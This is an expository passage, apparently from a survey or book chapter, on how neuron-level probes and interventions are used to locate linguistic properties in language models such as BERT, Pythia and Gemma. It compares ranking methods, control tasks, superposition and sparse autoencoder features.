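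Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe can learn random labels from the same activations almost as well.

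In the study of four pretrained models, selectivity for parts of speech in BERT rose from 14.5 with all neurons to 31.7 with the selected 400. The researchers take this as a sign of less memorisation and of a good selection. The probe did memorise less, as its accuracy on the random tags fell from about 82% to 64%. But any 400 neurons would leave less room to memorise, because cutting 9,984 neurons to 400 reduces the probe's weights from about 439,000 to 17,600. The study reports no selectivity for random sets of the same size, so the rise is weak evidence that the selection was good.

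*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because giving each word a fixed tag removes all ambiguity and may leave a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights, so the control measures the network as well as the probe. Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

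### Large sets and distributed properties

The research group treats a larger set as a sign that a property is more distributed, but the size of the set also depends on how much the neurons' information overlaps. When a property is spread over ten neurons, a probe needs all ten if each carries a different piece of information about it, and only one if they all carry the same information.

A good illustration comes from Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* They took BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and fine-tuned them on various tasks. Before and after, they retrained part-of-speech probes on the top 5% and the bottom 5% of neurons. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the top neurons first:

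| Model state | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.0; 94.9 | 96.7; 95.3 | 96.5; 91.2 |
| Fine-tuned on sentiment | 95.9; 94.2 | 95.6; 60.4 | 95.0; 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on matching questions to answers | 96.0; 94.6 | 95.8; 84.3 | 94.7; 10.3 |

The top 5% of neurons lost less than two points in every case. In XLNet, the bottom 5% supported a good probe before fine-tuning but were nearly useless afterwards. Tracking only how well a set of fixed size predicts parts of speech would have missed most of this change. BERT changed little, but in RoBERTa and XLNet the top neurons moved towards the lower layers, and probes on whole upper layers became much worse. The bottom-ranked neurons probably sit mainly in those upper layers, which fine-tuning had adapted to the new task.

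The longer study of 2023 added suffixes, dependency relations between words and multilingual models. Most importantly, it compared the selected neurons with random sets of the same size. A part-of-speech probe retrained on 5% of BERT's neurons was 95.9% accurate with the top neurons, 94.1% with random ones and 93.2% with the bottom ones, compared with 96.2% for the whole network. For parts of speech, semantic tags and chunking, random sets came within three points of the selected ones in all three models. Fan and colleagues, who include all three leaders of the group, likewise found that 100 random neurons from a BERT layer gave an average accuracy of 92%, and concluded that a probe's accuracy is a poor test of a ranking.

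Durrani and colleagues therefore describe the information as redundant, with many subsets of neurons each sufficient, and say it is still largely unknown whether the model uses it. The evidence supports this reading better than the one that equates large sets with distributed properties. BERT's neurons can be divided into twenty separate sets of 5%. If the random set they tested is typical, hardly any of the others would pass at δ = 1, but nearly all would at δ = 3.

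## Morphology in multilingual models: separating the ranking from the classifier

Random groups of BERT's neurons can predict parts of speech almost as well as top-ranked ones, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that its neurons came from a good ranking. Researchers usually rank neurons with a probe, give the top k to the same kind of probe, and treat its accuracy as the quality of the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes two problems with this procedure. The accuracy also depends on how good the probe is at classifying, and the top neurons may carry information that the model doesn't use.

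They studied both problems with morphology, the changes in a word's form that mark properties such as tense, number and gender.

### A bad ranking with a good classifier

Suppose two neurons, A and B, each output −1, 0 or 1. The table shows how often they output each value for 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense verbs:

| Neuron | Tense | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Past | 30 | 10 | 60 |
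| A | Present | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| B | Past | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| B | Present | 10 | 80 | 10 |

A logistic regression on a single neuron can set only one cut-off. Fitted to neuron A, it labels a verb as past if the activation is 1. This rule is right for 60 past-tense and 95 present-tense verbs, an accuracy of 77.5%. For neuron B, the same rule is right for 50 past-tense and 90 present-tense verbs, an accuracy of 70%.

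A Gaussian classifier instead fits a bell curve with its own mean and width to each tense, and predicts the tense whose curve is higher at the observed activation. Here the present-tense curve is narrow and the past-tense curve is wide, so the classifier labels both −1 and 1 as past. Its accuracy is 90% with A and 80% with B.

A is the better neuron for both classifiers, so a good ranking puts it first. Suppose one research group ranks A first and uses logistic regression, while another ranks B first and uses the Gaussian classifier. With one neuron each, the first group reports 77.5% and the second 80%. The second group's ranking looks better although it is worse, and we can see this only by testing both rankings with the same classifier.

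### Three ways to rank neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings. One adapts the elastic-net method of Dalvi and colleagues, which ranks neurons by the weights of a linear probe. The original method selects the same number of neurons for each label. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, and three of these are unimportant. Antverg and Belinkov therefore ranked neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels, which worked better in early experiments. Durrani and colleagues later found that ranking by weight size did much worse than the original method's merged ranking for parts of speech in BERT, so the better choice may depend on the task.

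Another ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They wanted to build a group greedily, by taking the best single neuron, then the neuron that helps most alongside it, and so on. With most probes, this requires a new fit for every candidate, so choosing 50 of 768 neurons would take about 38,000 fits for a single property.

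Their Gaussian probe needs only one. For each label v, such as "past", it estimates the average activation of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. The probability of the label given the activations h is then

p(v | h) = p(h | v)p(v) / (sum of p(h | u)p(u) over all labels u)

where p(h | v) is the height of the fitted Gaussian at h and p(v) is how common the label is. To get the probe for a smaller group of neurons, it is enough to delete the averages and covariances of the others, because those that remain don't change. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, as its weights do change. The price is the number of parameters. For one layer of BERT, each label needs 296,064 of them.

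Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking doesn't use a probe. They compute each neuron's average activation for every label and add up the absolute differences between all pairs of labels. If a neuron averages 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for three grammatical cases, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.6. For two labels, the score is the absolute difference between the two averages.

This ranking is closely related to the L1 probe. For a yes-or-no property and standardised activations, a neuron's starting pull is π(1 − π)Δ, and π is the same for every neuron. Ranking by mean difference is therefore the same as ranking by starting pull, and the top neuron is the first to enter an L1 fit as λ falls. The two methods can differ from the second neuron on, because only the L1 fit accounts for what the first already predicts. The ranking formula uses raw activations, however, so neurons with a large scale have an advantage.

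Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons out of 768 in each ranking. Two random groups of 100 would share 13 neurons on average, and three would share 1.69. In every case they examined, the three rankings shared more neurons than expected by chance, and the linear and mean-difference rankings usually had the most in common. Fan and colleagues found a 55% overlap between mean difference and an L1 probe in BERT, but little overlap between the Gaussian ranking and any other.

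The rankings also differ in how stable they are across languages. When neurons were ranked by mean difference, 70 of the top 100 for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French. The Gaussian ranking was rarely this consistent. This may be because it selects neurons greedily, so a slightly different first choice can change all the later ones.

### About 35 neurons for most attributes

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their probe to measure how concentrated morphology is in multilingual BERT and in fastText, an older system that represents each word with the same 300 numbers in every sentence. They covered 36 languages and selected up to 50 neurons for each attribute, using BERT's final layer. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons captured most of the information the probe could extract, compared with about 10 of fastText's 300 numbers. Just two BERT neurons largely separated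 the English present and past tenses.

The information score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the neurons remove, from 0 to 1. In Latin, the probe's accuracy was slightly above 65%, about the same as always guessing the most common label, and its information score was roughly zero. With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice as much as BERT, but with 50 dimensions the difference was only 0.053.

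The figure of 35 comes from a curve that flattens gradually, and it partly reflects the limits of the Gaussian probe. Real activations do not always follow a Gaussian distribution, and the estimated information can fall as neurons are added. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out that adding a neuron can never reduce the true information, so any decrease must come from the probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best score that any smaller selection had reached. This keeps the curve from falling, but a flat stretch may then mean either that the remaining neurons add nothing or that the probe can't use them.

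So the count of 35 is better evidence that a few neurons are enough to read an attribute than that the other 733 contain little information about it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred to select neurons by performance because they suspected that the size of a linear probe's weights is too sensitive to correlations between neurons, the neurons' variance and the penalty. Their count avoids some of these problems but depends on how the activations are distributed.

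### Crossing the rankings with the classifiers

To separate the ranking from the classifier, Antverg and Belinkov tried every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They used each of the three rankings in its proper order and in reverse, and added a random order. This gave seven orders and 14 combinations, which they tested with up to 150 neurons.

Their models were multilingual BERT and XLM-R, another transformer trained on many languages. The nine languages were Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, and the 13 attributes included case, gender, tense and part of speech. Few languages have all the attributes, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. They tested each pair at layers 2, 7 and 12, which made 156 cases for each model. They gave the probes only words that have the attribute, so a probe for tense had to distinguish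 past from present rather than verbs from other words.

In almost half of the cases, the results were as one would hope. All three proper orders beat the random order, which beat all three reversed ones. The remaining cases fell into two patterns in which the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov give an example of each:

| Case | Less accurate combination | More accurate combination |
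|---|---|---|
| Hindi part of speech, layer 12 | Linear classifier, its own ranking | Gaussian classifier, random or even reversed order |
| Russian animacy, layer 2 | Gaussian classifier, its own ranking | Linear classifier, random or reversed order |

In the Hindi example, the Gaussian classifier became the more accurate one only once it had enough neurons. In the Russian example, it fit the activations poorly. Its accuracy began to fall as it received more neurons, and for some numbers of neurons it was less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

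With the classifier held fixed, proper orders still did significantly better than random ones across the 156 cases, and random orders did better than reversed ones. Even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small groups, though its own ranking was better for larger groups. Greedy selection finds a few very informative neurons, but it considers a shrinking fraction of the possible groups as k grows, and it tends to miss informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian.

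The Gaussian classifier was also significantly more accurate than the linear one for six of the seven orders with ten neurons, and for five with 50 or 150. Part of this advantage came from memorising words, as its selectivity on control tasks was lower than the linear classifier's once the groups were large enough. Memorising is especially useful for parts of speech, because pronouns, determiners and similar classes contain only a few words, which occur often. Most of the part-of-speech cases followed the Hindi pattern.

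Fan and colleagues found a related bias when they tested rankings of BERT's neurons with an unpenalised linear classifier. With 30 neurons, the classifier's accuracy was 95% for a ranking from a linear probe with a squared penalty, 93% for one with an L1 penalty, 92% for mean difference and 81% for random neurons. They argue that a linear classifier favours rankings from linear probes, so we can't tell from these scores which ranking is best.

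Fan and colleagues proposed judging each ranking by how well it agrees with a pooled ranking from all the methods. Mean difference scored highest, at 0.53, compared with 0.47 for L1, 0.17 for the Gaussian ranking and 0.02 for random neurons. This removes the classifier but, as they acknowledge, introduces a different bias, because several similar methods can outweigh one that is different. Mean difference and L1 both favour neurons whose average changes with the label. Few methods would give a high rank to a neuron whose spread changes much more than its average, like those in the tense example, however informative it was.

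### Changing a word's form

To find out whether the model uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed their activations and let the remaining layers produce a word. They tested tense and number in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French, and checked the output with spaCy, a program that analyses grammar. A successful intervention changes the attribute but keeps the same underlying word. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts as a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not.

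Setting neurons to zero achieved very little. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the error rate. With 600 to 700 neurons at zero, the model made many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation. There was no clear difference between the rankings, and in some cases zeroing the bottom neurons changed the attribute more successfully than zeroing the top ones.

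One reason may be that the task was easy. Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word already in its input. Hundreds of neurons may be unnecessary for that but still matter when the model has to infer a missing word from context.

Their other intervention moves each selected neuron towards a different label:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

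With α = 1, a word with average past-tense activations would get average present-tense ones. Antverg and Belinkov used an α of 8 for the top-ranked neuron, decreasing to 0 for the lowest-ranked. If the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for one tense and 0.5 for the other, its activation changes by 2.4. They chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12, because larger values changed the attribute more often but also caused more unrelated errors.

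Moving neurons worked much better than setting them to zero. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons by mean difference changed the gender and kept the word in 37% of predictions, with a total error rate of 49%. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced no such changes and an error rate of 1%.

For each ranking, Antverg and Belinkov added neurons until the success rate levelled off. These are the results for layer 12 of multilingual BERT, with the success rate in percent followed by the number of neurons:

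| Attribute | Linear weights | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51; 60 | 41; 120 | 46; 30 |
| English number | 11; 130 | 4; 60 | 17; 110 |
| Spanish tense | 31; 130 | 18; 70 | 33; 60 |
| Spanish number | 23; 150 | 16; 140 | 40; 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26; 130 | 16; 110 | 35; 60 |
| French tense | 14; 150 | 7; 110 | 15; 90 |
| French number | 7; 110 | 11; 150 | 33; 120 |
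| French gender | 14; 170 | 6; 140 | 20; 60 |

Across all three layers, the mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small groups in the probing tests, never came first. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read from neurons overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it.

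That conclusion is sound, but the advantage of mean difference is partly built into the test. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of its difference in averages, which is the quantity this ranking sorts by. A neuron with a difference of 0.5 at the top of the mean-difference ranking moves by 4. A neuron with a difference of 0.05 at the top of another ranking moves by only 0.4, so it is less likely to affect the output even if the model relies on it. This is similar to testing a ranking with the classifier that produced it. Setting neurons to zero doesn't have this bias, and the rankings performed about equally in that test. A fairer test would scale the changes so that all groups move by the same total distance.

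Mean difference was also less dominant in XLM-R. It had the highest success rate in 11 cases and the linear ranking did in eight, with ties in the other five. For English tense in layer 7, the linear ranking reached 34% and mean difference only 9%.

The number of neurons in these groups depends heavily on the ranking. For English tense in layer 12 of multilingual BERT, it is 30, 60 or 120. The group size also depends on the network. Changing French number in layer 2 took 60 neurons in multilingual BERT (with a success rate of 25%) but only ten in CamemBERT, a French-only model (with a success rate of 51%). Antverg and Belinkov suggest that models of a single language are simpler and have smaller vocabularies.

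### Selecting neurons when properties are correlated

Properties often occur together in ordinary text, so a ranking for one can pick up neurons that respond to another. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose properties they could control. A program generated 382,459 training sentences from templates and labelled each with its voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. Treating each value as a yes-or-no property gives 11 properties.

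The main experiments varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain by changing how many training sentences had both. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so a probe that used positive words to recognise science would do badly on them. Probes on all the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, performed well until the correlation in the training sentences exceeded about 0.5.

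Mueller and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing k neurons in Pythia-70M, the smaller model. One chose the neurons with the largest weights in an L1 probe, and the other chose those with the largest differences in mean activation. These had been the most successful rankings in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, which also searched for provably best small groups. Mueller and colleagues trained a new probe on the chosen neurons and measured the correlation between its output and the true labels. L1 weights did better for very small k, but mean difference generally overtook them between k = 5 and k = 10.

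Mueller and colleagues don't explain the crossover, but there are two likely reasons for L1's early lead. The first is the correlation between domain and sentiment. Suppose 80% of the science sentences are positive, compared with a third of the others, and a neuron rises by 2 standard deviations on positive sentences regardless of domain. Its mean difference for science is 2 × (0.80 − 1/3) ≈ 0.93, so it ranks above a real science neuron with a difference of 0.9. An L1 probe can give the sentiment neuron little weight once other neurons predict science better. Wrongly including the sentiment neuron takes up a third of a group of three, but only a twentieth of a group of 20.

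Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose neurons A and B are almost identical and shift by 1 standard deviation when a property is present, while neuron C shifts by 0.8 and varies independently of them. Ranking by mean difference selects A and B, and a classifier using both is right about 69% of the time if half the examples have the property. An L1 probe would tend to select A and C, which raise the accuracy to 74%.

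In larger groups, the L1 probe's preference for neurons that don't repeat each other can become a drawback. If a neuron partly repeats others, the probe may give it a weight of zero, ranking it no higher than an irrelevant one. Ranking by mean difference keeps it near the top, where it can still help average out noise.

A small group chosen by L1 therefore need not contain the neurons that respond most strongly to the property. The number of neurons needed for a given score also depends on how they are ranked. In this experiment, which ranking scored better changed at around nine neurons, the size of the full-stop group in the translation model. If Sellam and colleagues had chosen nine units by mean difference, they might have found a quite different group that predicted full stops about as well. The crossover comes from one small model and sentences built from templates, so it may well occur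 at a different group size in other networks.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features that respond to one property affect only that property. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Most features were informative about only one property. But when the researchers set the best feature for a property to five times its highest normal value, probes on the model's last layer detected changes in other properties too. The average effect on the intended property was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined effect on all unrelated ones, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Each combined effect covered seven to nine unrelated properties, so the intended property still changed more than a typical unrelated one, about twice as much at the low end of that range.

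## Pythia models: fixing the group size in advance

In the translation study, the penalty determined how many units the probe kept. Gurnee and colleagues instead fixed the number of neurons, k, searched a layer for k neurons that predict a property well, and refitted a logistic regression on those neurons alone. Repeating this for many values of k gives a curve of F1 against k rather than a single count.

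Such a curve can distinguish layers on which a probe using all the neurons is equally accurate. Suppose half the words in a data set are full stops, and one neuron shifts by 4 standard deviations at each of them. A probe on this neuron is right 97.7% of the time, so the curve is high from k = 1. The 400 independent units from the earlier example, which each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, reach the same accuracy together. But the best probe is right only 54.0% of the time with one of them, 65.5% with 16 and 94.5% with 256, so the curve climbs slowly.

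### Searching for the best k neurons

The smallest network in the study has 2,048 neurons per layer, which can form about 1.4 billion groups of three. Trying every group soon becomes impractical, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best group. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared several ways of choosing a group.

Mueller and colleagues later compared two of these ranking methods, mean difference and L1 weights. Ranking by mutual information selects the k neurons whose activations most reduce uncertainty about the label. It can find a neuron whose activation has the same average for each label but a different spread.

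Adaptive thresholding fits an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, fits a new probe to those, and repeats this until k neurons are left. Refitting helps because near-duplicate neurons can split the weight in a single fit, making each look less important than it would alone.

Optimal sparse probing looks for a group of neurons that is provably the best. It uses an algorithm that Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) developed in *Sparse Classification*. The algorithm gives every neuron a switch and allows at most k switches to be on. For any setting of the switches, it computes the lowest loss a probe can reach and derives from this a lower limit on the loss of every other setting. It then tries the setting with the lowest limit and uses the result to tighten the limits. Once no remaining setting has a limit below the lowest loss found so far, no other group of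 k neurons can do better.

This partly solves the problem Antverg and Belinkov raised, that a probe's score mixes the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. If the group is the best one for a classifier, a low score can't come from a bad ranking. But to save time, Gurnee and colleagues gave the algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference (the other methods had 1,024), so it couldn't choose a neuron that mean difference had missed. They also stopped each search after 60 seconds, often before it had finished when k was large. Even when a search finishes, the group is optimal only for the training loss of one particular classifier, which doesn't guarantee the best F1 on new text.

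These are the average F1 scores on new text, using the best layer for each model and property:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

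Apart from random neurons, the methods differ by at most two points at any k, so the choice of method hardly affects the curve, though it could still affect which neurons are in the group. Random neurons also do fairly well. In most of the data sets, between 11% and 26% of the examples had the property. At a base rate of 20%, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of only 0.33, while eight random neurons average 0.755.

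Ranking neurons by mean difference works better than ranking them by L1 weights at k = 1, but worse from k = 3 onwards. Mueller and colleagues found the reverse with correlated properties, which can distort the mean-difference ranking in small groups. Without such correlations, mean difference has an advantage at k = 1 because the neuron with the largest weight in a fit on all neurons may not be the one that predicts best alone. L1 could then gain as k grows by avoiding near-duplicate neurons. Neither ranking seems to give better small groups in general.

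Exact search can affect the size of a group more than its accuracy. On a gene dataset, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the lasso selected 171 genes, while their exact methods reached similar accuracy with 50 genes in one case and 30 in another. The number of units an L1 probe selects can therefore be several times larger than the smallest group with similar accuracy.

### Seven sizes of one model

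Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from Pythia, a family of language models by the research group EleutherAI. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and between 12,288 and 524,288 feed-forward neurons. EleutherAI trained all seven on the same text in the same order, so differences between them should mostly reflect size.

The study covers more than 100 properties, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and facts about people. Most labels apply to single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes one at a time. For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, the study averages each neuron's activation over the passage. In training, examples with the property get the same total weight as examples without it, so the base rate does not affect a neuron's starting pull.

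### Three neurons for "social security"

Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. To find neurons that respond to the phrase, Gurnee and colleagues compared 2,000 short texts that ended with it against 4,000 that ended with "social" and a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with "security" after a different first word. They did the same for 20 other phrases, such as "prime factors" and "living room".

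Many single neurons separated a phrase from its near misses almost perfectly, so a group of one was enough for this data. But when the researchers ran the neurons on a much wider range of text, each responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" among many other things. Its strongest activations in 300 million tokens of text showed only part of this variety. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

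Gurnee and colleagues then took three neurons from the same layer that each responded to "social security". Each was often more active on something else, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other text they observed. An invented example shows how this can work:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
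| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| living room | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No cut-off on a single neuron separates "social security" from everything else, but a cut-off of 2.5 on the sum does. The number of neurons a probe needs therefore depends on which examples are labelled 0. One neuron is enough to distinguish "social security" from "social media", but distinguishing it from everything else takes three.

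This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because only one can end at any given position, so no two of them need the same neuron at the same time. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons per layer. If every phrase had its own group of three neurons, and no two phrases shared more than one neuron, the layer would have room for about 11 million phrases.

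The experiment covers only 21 phrases, so it doesn't directly show that the layer has more features than neurons. To support that claim, Gurnee and colleagues rely on an argument about how much information language models store. GPT-3, for example, has roughly 5 million neurons and can probably recognise more people's names than that.

The layer might instead encode phrases in directions unrelated to its neurons, as in the earlier rotation calculation. To test this, the researchers used random matrices to mix the activations, then compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best single coordinates of the mixture. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, the neurons predicted phrases better than the coordinates did, so individual neurons are meaningful there.

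They also plotted the log loss against k for these phrases. The loss fell steadily, then stopped falling at a fairly sharp bend. They suggest the bend might indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. That group size would be better founded than most, since neither a penalty nor an accuracy threshold sets it, but it would still depend on the easy comparison with near misses.

### One neuron for French

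Other properties seem to have a neuron of their own. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only in French text, patent documents or Go code. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

They set a French neuron to zero throughout each text and measured how well the model predicted the next token. In the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other languages was nearly unchanged. In the largest model, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

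The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons, perhaps because each neuron is a smaller part of the network. Or the larger model may have more French neurons, and the others make up for the missing one. A probe with k = 1 can identify French in both models, but the neuron it selects matters far more in the smaller one. Removing single neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about these facts.

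It is also hard to be sure that a neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron is active on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. A neuron could respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at the output weights of neurons that are always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most capitalised words, such as "However", and lower that of most lower-case words. Exceptions include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to complete web addresses. Single neurons that respond to sentence endings can therefore have an obvious use in a language model, which makes it more plausible that some of the nine full-stop units in the translation model did more than identify a symbol.

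### How the curves change with scale

Gurnee and colleagues compared the seven models by using adaptive thresholding to reduce k from 256 to 1. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same F1. Programming languages and facts about people became sparser with scale, meaning that small groups of neurons predicted them better. Sparsity hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some simple properties of the text, such as capital letters, were sparser in the smallest models.

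They suggest that two processes have opposite effects on the number of neurons a probe needs as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features, so a fact that has no dedicated neuron in a small model may get one in a large model. But a larger model may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A single neuron for words in capitals might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalised for emphasis online. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons, even though the model represents them in more detail.

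Part of the average trend could come from searching more neurons. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, eight times as many as a layer of the smallest, and there are 32 layers to choose from instead of six. The best single neuron from a larger set tends to match a property better by chance, even if no neuron is dedicated to that property.

### Several neurons, three explanations

If one neuron predicts a property poorly but several together predict it well, the layer may represent it in superposition. But the property may also be a union of narrower properties or a conjunction of broader ones.

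Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with neurons they found that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. Suppose there are five such neurons, each active for a different fifth of all athletes and for nobody else. One neuron then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for "is an athlete", which gives an F1 of 0.33. The F1 rises to 0.75 with three neurons and reaches 1 with all five. "Is an athlete" is the union of what the five neurons detect, so the group needs all five, although each has a single clear meaning.

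"Is a living female soccer player" is a conjunction. A model could represent it with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. If each property is true of half the people in the data, independently of the others, any one of these neurons detects the conjunction with a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25. The F1 is 0.40 with one neuron, 0.67 with two and 1 with all three.

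The three cases leave different traces:

| Explanation | One neuron alone | On an example with the property | On other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Few false alarms, many misses | Usually one neuron is active | Each is mostly inactive |
| Conjunction | Few misses, many false alarms | All are active | Each responds to one broader property |
| Superposition | Few misses, many false alarms | All are active | Each responds to unrelated things |

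Checking which neurons are active together can identify a union, but it can't distinguish a conjunction from superposition. Researchers can only tell those two apart by looking at a wide range of text and judging whether the things that activate a neuron have anything in common. Even the athlete neurons differ from what the probe suggested. They respond to most words connected with a sport, not only to the names of athletes, and the supposed hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada.

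The label "verb", for example, fits the neurons badly. When Gurnee and colleagues probed the largest model for "is a verb", they found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It is active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A probe for passive verbs found a different neuron, active on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions. A probe for all verbs would gain from using both neurons, which is consistent with the mixed-label explanation for the translation model's large verb group.

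A large group may also mean that the network has no separate representation of the property. In a data set of true and false statements, small groups of neurons predicted falsehood poorly, but accuracy rose with group size, reaching 90% at around k = 1,024. Gurnee and colleagues think the probe was picking up a pattern of confusion caused by unexpected statements rather than a representation of truth.

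Conversely, a small group can understate how many neurons matter. The paper warns that a search for the sparsest probe may leave out important neurons that are redundant on the data. If a layer had ten identical French neurons, the curve would be high at k = 1 and flat after that, just as if there were only one. To find the others, one would have to remove the selected neurons from the data, search again, and repeat until the score drops.

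### Learned features as units

If a layer stores phrases in overlapping groups of neurons, it might be better to count something else. One option is the features of a sparse autoencoder, which computes them from a list of activations x, for example with

f = max(0, Wx + b)

and then reconstructs x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero for any given token. In the invented example above, an autoencoder could learn a feature that is active only when A, B and C are active together. "Social security" would then need one unit instead of three.

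A transcoder has a similar form but imitates a whole feed-forward layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output using a long list of mostly inactive features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text was spam or whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and converted them to autoencoder features. They then chose the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-regularised logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations.

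They picked the method that did best on held-out training examples, to imitate a researcher who has to choose without seeing the test data. When autoencoder probes were among the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the data sets. These probes also did not help on average when data was scarce or when labels were rare or wrong.

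The other methods could use every activation, so the study doesn't compare the number of features with the number of neurons. But it shows that a single feature can seem to match a property when it doesn't. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Another feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that data set were more likely to end with a full stop.

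### Neurons against transcoder features

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, directly compared neurons in MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, another name for feed-forward layers) with transcoder features. They chose the k neurons or k features with the largest mean difference, fitted a probe and measured its AUC. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

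They used the same 113 tasks and also 1,500 two-word phrases, with near misses like those in the Pythia study. The table shows average AUC for some of the models, with the single best unit and with a larger group. The larger group has four units for the 113 tasks and eight for the phrases, where the figures are for the first layer:

| Test and model | One neuron | One feature | Several neurons | Several features |
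|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| 113 tasks, Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Phrases, Gemma 3 4B | 0.891 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Phrases, Qwen 3 4B | 0.946 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

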